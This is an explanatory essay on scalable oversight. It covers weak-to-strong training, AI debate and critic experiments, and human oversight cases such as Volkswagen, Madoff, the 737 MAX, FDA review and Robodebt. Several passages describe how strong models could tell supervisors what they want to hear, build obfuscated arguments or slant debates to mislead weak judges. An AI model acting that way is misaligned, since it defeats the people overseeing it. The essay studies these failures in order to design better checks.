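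The method can also fail when the new cases differ from the ones the teacher learned on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label images corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its teacher. Jeon and colleagues compare this to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. A benefits regulator could have the same problem if it trained a teacher on cases from before a change in the law.

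Their partial remedy is to use several teachers and let the student learn during training how much weight to give each. This beat the best alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data, and the student usually came to rely most on the best teacher, even though it saw no correct answers.

Without correct answers, it is not always possible to tell whether training a student on a teacher's labels helped or did harm. Li and Cai give an example of two possible worlds in which the cases, the teachers' labels and the student's predictions are all the same. In one world, training on the first teacher's labels gives a student with an average squared error of 4.25, worse than the teacher's 3.25. In the other, the student's error is 8.25, better than the teacher's 11.25. A limited number of correct answers can settle the question. For choosing between teachers, the number needed depends on how many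 differences between them remain unresolved, not on the size of the student.

A large capability gap between teacher and student hurts results on some tasks but not others. With the same teacher, a larger student recovered less of the performance gap on chess puzzles but more of it on the language questions. Burns and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference, so a regulator couldn't safely assume that a method that works across a small capability gap will work across a large one.

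### Training a model and checking an institution

These experiments don't put the teacher in the position of an outsider who has to decide whether to believe an agency, because the student has no claim it wants the teacher to accept and no reason to hide what it knows. Even so, Burns and colleagues think their results may be too optimistic about future models. Models trained on huge amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, and may learn to say that instead of what they know to be true.

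*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) comes a little closer to checking, because the weak model criticises the strong model's answers instead of labelling examples. In one experiment, comments from a model with 1.7 billion parameters improved the training of one with 4 billion. The strong model used the comments to improve, but an agency with something to hide could use such comments to learn which faults outsiders notice.

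The method also requires the power to train the model, and citizens can't train the agency's model. Even someone who could would struggle to know whether the training had worked. Every score in these experiments compares the student's answers with correct answers that a real checker wouldn't have. Burns and colleagues consulted such correct answers many times while developing their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half the language tasks for a fairer test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks people can't judge reliably, developers have to predict how a model will behave instead of measuring it.

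A failure could therefore go unnoticed. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested related methods that use no labels, or labels only for easy cases, under more realistic conditions. The methods did worse when the data had a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth, and they were often overconfident on questions about values. Whether a policy serves claimants best is partly a question about values, and a strong model may have no settled answer for training to draw out.

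### A regulator that trains its own tool

The method is more useful to a regulator that trains a strong open model of its own. It then has full control over the training, and its model has no stake in the agency's decisions. Suppose doctors have settled 20,000 appeals under an old disability benefit, but almost none under a new one that uses the same forms. The regulator could follow the approach of Uzunoğlu and colleagues:

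1. Have a small model judge the old appeals, and train a filter to recognise, from the model's internal activity, when its judgement is correct.
2. Have the small model judge 100,000 files from the new benefit, and keep only the judgements that the filter trusts most.
3. Train the strong model on those judgements.
4. Ask a panel of doctors to decide 1,000 new files drawn at random, and use them only to test the result.

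Uzunoğlu and colleagues' own results are encouraging. On general-knowledge questions, they compared students trained on filtered labels with students trained on correct answers in eight teacher-student pairs. Five pairs showed no significant difference, and in one the filtered labels did better. On hard competition mathematics, training on filtered labels from a teacher that solved only about 4% of the problems raised a student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, while training on correct answers raised it to 27.4%. However, the filter became less reliable when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. If the new benefit replaced the forms with interviews, the old appeals might be of little use.

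Without the 1,000 files, the regulator couldn't tell whether the training worked. If the tool is right about 90% of the time, the files measure its accuracy to within about two percentage points. The regulator should also check whether the weak labels add anything. Li and Cai find that combining weak labels with correct answers can beat using correct answers alone when the correct answers are few and the weak labels capture most of the pattern. If the doctors tend to underrate mental illness, the tool will probably learn to do the same, and the test won't reveal it.

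This is only partly a case of a weak checker keeping up with a strong producer. The people supervising the training can be weak, but the regulator needs a strong model, the computing power to train it and doctors to decide the test cases.

Even a successful tool could not reliably overrule the agency. Suppose 1% of the agency's million decisions are wrong, each decision is a simple yes or no, and the tool is right 90% of the time whether the agency is right or wrong. The tool would disagree with 9,000 of the agency's 10,000 wrong decisions, but also with 99,000 of its right ones, so the tool would be wrong in more than nine out of ten disagreements. It would still help the doctors choose which decisions to check, since about one in 12 of the decisions it flags would be wrong, compared with one in 100 of those picked at random.

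## Does a weak judge do better when two strong AIs argue?

When a regulator's tool disagrees with the benefits agency about a case, somebody has to decide which is right. A person who can't judge the case unaided could listen to the two systems argue and then decide. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed this approach, called debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Both AIs see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the AI that said the most true and useful things. Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim that experiments have to test in each setting.

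### Following one line of argument

The board game Go shows how a weak judge could follow a debate. A novice can't tell whether a much stronger player's move is good, but she can ask a second strong player for the best reply, then ask the first player to answer it, and so on until the game ends. Then she only has to count the score. The game covers a tiny fraction of the possible moves. But both players chose the best moves they could find, so the result is also evidence about the moves they didn't play.

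Suppose the benefits agency refuses a claimant because her savings exceed £6,000. A critic (an AI that examines the agency's decision) objects that £3,000 of the savings is compensation for an injury, which the statute excludes for a year after payment. The agency's model replies that she received it more than a year ago. The critic points to a bank record of the payment, dated nine months ago. The judge now only has to read one date and can ignore the rest of the file, because each side has already picked its best point.

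In theory, if the judge is a fast program and the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. A single producer can reach the same class by answering random questions. The judge in a debate doesn't need the random numbers or the algebra, but does need a second debater as strong as the first.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits but could see only a few pixels of each image. When two AIs competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The AIs could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change their colour. Debate needs some facts like this that neither side can fake, such as the bank record in the benefits case.

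### A dispute over a million steps

Computer scientists had already used rival parties to check long calculations. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a client with little computing power that gives the same job to several servers. The client is guaranteed the right answer if at least one server is honest, even if it doesn't know in advance which one.

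Suppose the agency simulates a new policy in 1,000,000 steps and reports a cost of £2.1 billion. A university runs the same program on the same data and gets £2.6 billion. A legislator's aide can't run the simulation on her laptop, so she asks both parties for their results halfway through. If they agree at that point, the dispute concerns the second half, and otherwise it concerns the first. She then halves the disputed part again. If the agency's run went wrong at step 700,000, the search goes like this:

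| Round | Step at which they compare results | Do they agree? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | 500,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | 250,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | 125,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Yes | 62,500 |
| 5 | 718,750 | No | 31,250 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,000 | No | 1 |

After 20 rounds, the parties agree on the numbers before step 700,000 and disagree on the numbers after it. That step may be a single addition. The aide does it herself and sees who is right. A billion steps would take only 30 rounds.

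The agency gains nothing by lying about the intermediate results. The university's numbers are always right, so any result that both parties accept is right too. At some step the agency has to go from a true number to a false one, and the halving always ends at such a step.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, describes a prototype of this method for Windows programs that ran efficiently on commercial cloud servers. The agency also avoids the heavy computation that cryptographic proofs need. But the aide has to rely on at least one party being honest, and the university has to run the whole simulation.

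*Refereed Learning* (2025) uses a similar idea to ask fewer questions of an expensive source, which for the agency might be a panel of doctors. The checker asks two producers what the source would answer. The first time they disagree, it asks the source that question, learns which producer is lying, and relies on the other from then on. As with the audit of disability decisions, though, a mismatch doesn't prove a lie if honest doctors could disagree about the case.

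### When nobody can find the flaw

The university can always tell which half of the calculation contains the error, because it can compute the right result at any step. Many arguments can't be checked this way. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people acted as the debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

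Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The honest debater can use a standard test to prove that it has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says it has none, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but she'd have to factor the number to know which. If she guesses, her opponent can split the range she picked in two as well. Guessing the right half 20 times in a row succeeds about once in a million attempts.

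Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that flaws in her own proof would be much easier to find. They had more trouble with physics questions. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a related statement that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway. She argues that the statement supports her answer, then defends it with another statement of the same kind, and repeats this until she is either defending something true or has built up enough false assumptions to support nearly anything.

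A judge can't reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments can be long too. Two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out had about 30 steps each when they were less than half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. If an argument has 60 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is about 55%.

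The agency's claim that its policy serves claimants best could easily rest on an argument like this. A rival economist might see that the agency's forecast contradicts what happened in a neighbouring country, but be unable to say which of its 400 assumptions is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This requires an argument that is either short enough to search or can be wrong only if it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. For example, an experienced doctor may be right to feel 90% sure of a diagnosis without being able to give reasons that a layperson could check one by one.

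The researchers did find remedies for some simpler tricks. In one trick, a debater says something ambiguous and later picks whichever meaning is convenient. To prevent this, the organisers save a copy of the AI from the moment it made the statement. The opponent can ask the copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know which point is now in dispute. Outsiders could do this with an agency's model only if the agency let them question saved copies.

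### Giving every step a probability

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by having the debaters write out the entire argument, so the honest side can always win with a feasible amount of work. But this gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that debaters can go straight to the disputed point.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) keep the shorter format and give the two AIs different jobs:

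1. The prover makes a claim and divides it into smaller claims that support it.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If the prover has hidden it so well that she can't find it either, she can't tell which of the estimator's probabilities is wrong, so on average she gains nothing. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give both statements a middling probability, and the prover would have to factor the number to know which one to attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can choose probabilities the prover can't exploit, using about as much computation as the prover does.

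An honest prover can also lose, because she wins reliably only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. Suppose her argument has 50 steps, all true and all necessary, and the estimator gives each a probability of 98%. Each estimate is off by two points, but together they imply that the conclusion has a 36% chance of being true. The prover can't point to a serious mistake in any of the estimates, so the procedure rejects her argument.

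A disability award supported by a specialist's letter, prescription records and an employer's account might be stable, because it could survive some doubt about any one of them, while an award that depends on a long chain of legal conditions would not be. The procedure therefore protects against false acceptances but allows false rejections. It also assumes that an honest prover can find the right answers to her own smaller claims, and that the people who judge the last step are reliable.

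An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed it and are now co-authors. A general reader had little chance of noticing the error.

### Judges who can't see the evidence

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for its answer before the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, used questions about a passage that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. It assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Judges did better with two debaters than with one consultant.

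Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage. When judges heard from a consultant instead, they became less accurate as the consultant became more capable. According to Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in a paper on confirmation bias, this happened because judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, who were wrong half the time.

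Some of this benefit may come from access to evidence rather than better judgement. If a judge can't see a text, even one accurate quotation helps, and two opponents will quote different parts of it. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could usually see the whole problem, and found that debate had smaller gains over consultancy.

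Outsiders can lack either the evidence or the expertise to judge a decision. A claimants' association that has the agency's letter but not the file would gain a lot from a critic who can read the file and quote it. An association that has the whole file but can't assess a spinal injury needs a critic who makes the injury easier to judge, which is harder to provide.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate when the consultant must argue for a wrong answer half the time, because a real agency usually argues for an answer it has reason to think right. "Open consultancy", in which the AI chooses its own answer, is a fairer comparison.

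### When does a critic help?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used this fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their judges could see everything, as in the experiments where debate had helped least. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

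The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Producer and critic | Judge | Problems | Solved alone (producer / judge) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
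| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% / 65% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% / 59% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

When the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, the gain for the first pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The original instructions had told the judge to distrust the producer's defence and work through an example itself. Without a critic, those instructions apparently led the smaller model to overrule correct solutions.

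In all three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at spotting errors than the judge was with only the solution to go on, and the judge tested what the critic said. If the critic claimed that a program failed on a certain input, the judge traced what the program did with that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed cases where the gpt-oss judge had reached the right verdict, and found that it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% of those with one.

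Every model was better at judging solutions than at producing them, which supports the idea that checking is easier. But this difference was also large in the two pairs where debate failed, so it doesn't predict when a critic will help.

Debate mainly reduced false acceptances, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairs, while false rejections hardly changed. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without the rest of the exchange. An outsider could therefore save effort by asking for one independent critique and skipping the argument. Hearing more from the producer's side did not provide the same benefit. When a second consultant argued for a solution of its own, the judge did no better in one pair and worse in another.

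The result that bears most directly on weak checkers comes from replacing the judge in the first pair with a model as strong as the debaters:

| Judge | Score with the producer alone | Score with a critic too |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 80.5 | 83.7 |

The weaker judge with a critic did at least as well as the stronger judge without one. A critic can evidently make up for a judge's lack of ability, at least when the gap between the judges is this small. But in all three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the judge was mostly passing on what the critic knew.

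Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. All the problems had definite right answers, and nobody was trying to deceive the judge. The critic was the same model as the producer, so the two probably shared many blind spots. The experiment doesn't show how well a weaker critic from another developer would do.

### How people judge debates

People may be easier to mislead than these judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using 68 AI-written debates about detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most, one side also used a rhetorical trick: repeating its first impression, arguing at greater length, using jargon, or including a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit.

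On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The experiment was too small to show that any single trick worked. It may also overstate the danger, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge towards the side using it and turned none against that side.

People chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier. Overall, people were right only about half the time, which is about what they would get by guessing.

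People who said they had relied on physical evidence did better, and were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others who explained their choice. This fits the behaviour of the successful AI judges, who tested specific claims. But people who look for physical evidence may just be more careful readers.

Judges also tend to trust a system that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

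Hearing arguments for both sides could also lead judges to reject more correct decisions. As with the regulator's tool, most of the agency's decisions are correct, so even a slightly higher rate of false rejections could add more false rejections than extra errors caught. An association would do better to hold debates only about decisions it already has reason to doubt.

A judge can reach the correct verdict and still form false impressions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can usually win with any of several arguments and may choose among them for another purpose. For example, an agency could honestly win 200 debates about individual claimants but always choose arguments that mention fraud. Every verdict would be right, but the judge might come to believe that most claimants cheat.

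Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the 2023 protocol. In that protocol, the judge overrules a debater only when a report is clearly inaccurate, so a debater can slant every report slightly and convey more of its own message with each round. The judge can make this harder by looking for a consistent slant across many rounds, but that takes more work.

### Who would supply the critic?

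Debate lets the judge be less capable, but only if there is also a strong, independent critic who can see the evidence. The university had to run the same million steps as the agency, and the estimator needs about as much computation as the prover. If the agency switches to a far better model, the claimants' association might be able to keep its old judge but would probably need a better critic.

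The people most likely to criticise an agency have interests of their own. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when a decision-maker can trust what such people report. In their model, these people can withhold facts but can't lie about them.

A well-informed decision-maker may not need competing parties. If an agency with 12 offices publishes the error rates of 11, a sceptical reader will assume that the twelfth is the worst, which gives the agency a reason to publish that one too. But this doesn't work on a reader who doesn't know there is a twelfth office. For less informed people, competition between parties can replace knowledge and scepticism, provided the parties' interests are opposed enough that somebody gains by revealing whatever the agency would like to hide.

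Claimants have that interest when the agency underpays them but not when it overpays them, so overpayments would need a different critic, such as the finance ministry. The company that supplied the agency's model would be a poor critic of either kind of error, because it also looks bad when the model fails. A competing AI company would be keen to expose the model's errors, except for those its own model makes too. The agency could run a second copy of its model as the critic, as Elasky and colleagues did, but it would then control both sides of the debate.

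Claimants are the most natural critics, but they are also the least able to pay for a strong model. One public critic could serve all of them, as well as the courts and the press, because a critique of a decision is just as useful however many people read it. A legislature could make the agency pay for the critic and let the claimants' association choose it. The law would also have to give the critic access to the files, because it can't cite a bank record it doesn't have.

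## Which checks on real institutions needed matching expertise?

Long before AI models could argue in front of a judge, regulators and researchers were checking organisations that knew far more than they did. Five cases, involving car exhausts, investments, airliners, medicines and welfare debts, help show when a checker needs expertise close to the producer's and when a measurement or a letter is enough.

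### Measuring exhaust on the road

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly, so it decided to test diesel cars sold in the United States for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of polluting gases. In *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount that their team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $193,662 and received about $69,387.

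The team fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them through Californian cities, along highways and up a mountain. California's official laboratory also tested two of the cars. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) gives the results without naming the makers, but the later slides identify them.

| Car | NOx in the official laboratory test | NOx on the road |
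|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on the mountain route, where it was about 10 times the limit |

The researchers ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars indicated a fault, and the portable equipment gave readings close to the laboratory's when both measured the same Passat. The road tests also started with warm engines, which usually pollute less than cold ones.

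Thompson and colleagues didn't need to read Volkswagen's software, which cleaned the exhaust properly only when it detected the official test. But their measurements didn't show that Volkswagen had cheated. European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road exceeded their emissions limits by four to seven times on average, and exhaust systems can work poorly at low speeds for ordinary technical reasons. Thompson and colleagues made no accusation and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

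Finding the cause took regulators with legal powers. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, the state and federal agencies investigated after the university's results raised questions. In September 2015, almost 16 months after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted what it had done when the agencies demanded an explanation. The software was in cars from as early as the 2009 model year, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that they emitted up to 40 times the limit.

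The university team were specialists in diesel emissions, and they needed that expertise to choose the routes, calibrate the equipment and recognise suspicious readings. Still, measuring an engine's exhaust takes far fewer people and much less money than designing the engine. But the $69,387 may understate what such checks cost, because the researchers were hoping for good results and found the discrepancy by chance. An agency looking for cheating might pay for many road tests without finding any.

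The main weakness of the official test was that carmakers knew exactly what it involved. Regulators had reason to expect cheating, since the American government had sued Volkswagen over similar devices in 1974. Carder and colleagues suggest adding surprise driving routines, much as an interactive proof relies on questions that the producer can't predict.

### Asking who held Madoff's shares

Bernard Madoff told his clients he was buying and selling shares and options (contracts to trade at a set price) for them. In fact he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying clients who withdrew money with other clients' deposits. His statements were false, but he couldn't alter the records of the Depository Trust Company, which tracks the shares that American brokers hold.

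The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes how consultants compared Madoff's paperwork with the depository's records. For 26 January 2005, the paperwork for a single client fund listed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies, almost 400 times the 90,200 shares that the depository's records showed for his firm. Most of those 90,200 shares probably belonged to a separate part of his business.

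The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American investment regulator, could have made this comparison years earlier. It received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, according to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the SEC inspector general's evidence to the Senate. The SEC opened two investigations and three examinations in response, but never confirmed his trades with an independent third party. In 1992 its staff looked at depository records, but they got them from Madoff. For the 2004 examination they drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulator for trading data, then decided the data would take too long to review and didn't send the letter.

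ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* reports that Madoff gave the SEC his depository account number in 2006 and assumed that a call on Monday morning would expose him, but the SEC did not check.

The examiners' lack of relevant experience was a separate failing. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the offices running the two main examinations had little experience verifying investment returns and account balances. Their examiners didn't understand how Madoff's trades settled, meaning how shares and money changed hands. Other SEC staff, who examined investment advisers, would have known to check who held the shares, but nobody asked them to help.

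More outside evidence might not have been enough without some of that experience, because SEC staff twice received answers that should have alarmed them. In 2005 Barclays, a bank that Madoff said he used to clear trades, replied that his account had no recent transactions. It added that a British affiliate also did business with a Madoff company, but the staff never contacted the affiliate. In a later investigation, the brokers' regulator reported that Madoff held no options on the date the SEC had asked about, and the staff took no further steps.

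Some private investors had the expertise that the SEC lacked. They understood options well enough to doubt that anyone could trade as many as Madoff claimed, and several decided not to invest. But unlike the SEC, investors and their auditors had no right to see the trading records that could have settled the question.

The SEC lacked the expertise to catch Madoff, but it needed much less than he claimed to have. An examiner who knew how trades settle could have caught him without being able to run a hedge fund. She would have needed some persistence, because Madoff told examiners he traded in Europe, so a gap in the American trading data alone might not have convinced them. The consultants who made the comparison in 2009 had the advantage of knowing he was guilty.

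To address both failings, the inspector general recommended that examiners be required to verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party, and that half of them earn a professional qualification within three years. The failed examinations also did harm, because Madoff cited them to hesitant investors as evidence that he was honest.

### Judging a flight-control system

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots had to recognise what was happening and stop it. Two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people.

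After the crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the aircraft, set up a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other countries' or regions' aviation authorities. Press reports on the panel's findings describe three separate problems:

- Boeing hadn't adequately briefed regulators about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).
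- The FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, and they didn't know enough about MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2019) reports.
- The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf, and AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says the panel found evidence of "undue pressures" on them.

The FAA relied on Boeing engineers who understood the aircraft but worked for the company that wanted to sell it. The agency's own staff, though independent, couldn't properly judge the system. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that nobody evaluated MCAS as an integrated function during certification, so even accurate checks of its separate parts could have missed the danger.

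Claims Journal's *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet* (2019) notes that the panel didn't need all its members to agree, so some findings may have come from a minority. The panel also didn't trace in detail how the FAA had reached its decision. We therefore can't tell from its findings whether enough specialists would have caught the fault without better information from Boeing.

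An independent measurement like the one that exposed Volkswagen would have been much less useful here. A car with the forbidden software polluted on nearly every journey, but MCAS was dangerous mainly when a sensor failed. Regulators generally expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 300 years.

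Engineers deal with this by causing failures on purpose, for example by feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator. The test may be quick, but somebody has to know that MCAS exists, what it can do and which failure to try. A non-specialist can see why it is worrying that a single sensor can make the aircraft dive, once a critic has pointed it out. But it takes a specialist to find that problem among thousands of interacting parts, and to judge whether the proposed repair creates another one.

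### Reanalysing a drug trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally judges a new drug without testing it on patients itself. The manufacturer runs the trials and submits the results, including data on individual patients. FDA statisticians can rerun the analyses, its doctors can investigate deaths and side effects, and its inspectors can compare the data with the records at some of the hospitals.

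Reviewing a drug costs much less than developing it. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA charged about $4.3 million to review an application with clinical data, while estimates of the average cost of developing a new drug usually range from about $1 billion to more than $2 billion. The fee doesn't cover everything the FDA spends on reviewing drugs, but even a $20 million review would cost only 2% as much as developing a $1 billion drug.

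The comparison overstates how much the FDA saves by reviewing evidence, because development costs usually include spending on drugs that failed. Someone checking a successful drug would need to repeat only its main trials. A late-stage trial often costs tens of millions of dollars, so reviewing the evidence is still cheaper than repeating the trials, but by a much smaller factor than the comparison suggests.

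FDA reviewers need expertise to judge, for example, which patients a trial's results should count. Suppose 1,000 patients take a new drug and 1,000 take a placebo. Side effects lead 200 of the first group to quit, and 480 of the remaining 800 improve. In the placebo group, 50 people quit, and 475 of the remaining 950 improve. Counting only the patients who stayed, the manufacturer reports that the drug helped 60% and the placebo 50%. If the FDA counts everyone who started, and treats those who quit as not having improved, the figures are 48% and 47.5%, and the drug's advantage shrinks from 10 percentage points to half a point.

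The second calculation is as easy as the first, but the reviewer needs the skill to ask what happened to the missing patients and to know how to count them. The FDA employs doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists, toxicologists and chemists to answer other questions, such as whether a fall in blood pressure will prevent strokes or whether three cases of liver damage are a coincidence. Many of them have much the same training as the people who tested the drug, though they don't need to be able to invent it.

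The FDA's rules also make the manufacturer's evidence easier to judge. In most large trials, a random draw decides who gets the drug, and the manufacturer states the main outcome and the planned analysis before it sees the results. Stating these in advance makes it harder to search through 20 outcomes and report the one that happened to look good. A similar commitment would stop a benefits agency from choosing its rule after seeing the cases.

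The FDA's most important power is to refuse approval. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and the reviewer Frances Kelsey, who had degrees in medicine and pharmacology, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. She could withhold approval without proving that the drug caused birth defects. When doctors abroad made that connection in late 1961, the FDA still hadn't approved the drug.

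However, reviewers can't learn from trials what the trials didn't measure. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. When a harm is rare or slow to appear, expert reviewers have the same problem as the aviation regulator and need to keep collecting evidence after approval.

### Seeing Robodebt's mistake

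Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began in 2015 and looked for debts from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year, although the benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she has no income. A man earns A$1,000 every fortnight and hides it when he claims benefits. The tax office has the same annual figure for both, A$26,000. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight each, so she appears to have hidden income too.

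Anyone who can divide a year's income by 26 can see that the annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner who led the official inquiry called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The claimant in this example would also know the result was wrong, because she would remember losing her job.

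Proving that a debt was wrong was harder, because people had to find payslips or bank statements that could be more than five years old, sometimes from employers that had closed. The government had far more staff and money, but it left the checking to the people it was accusing. The government was also a checker itself, since it was testing what people had said about their income. It made a false rejection when it treated an honest report as false.

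The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. According to Mortgage Business, a trade news site, the government had issued unlawful debts totalling A$1.73 billion to more than 400,000 people.

Many people noticed the error. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that an administrative tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, and that several oversight bodies looked into the scheme. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

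More expertise inside the government didn't help much either. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Its commissioner also described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. A claimant who won at the tribunal could get her own debt cancelled, but the government didn't have to correct everyone else's as a result.

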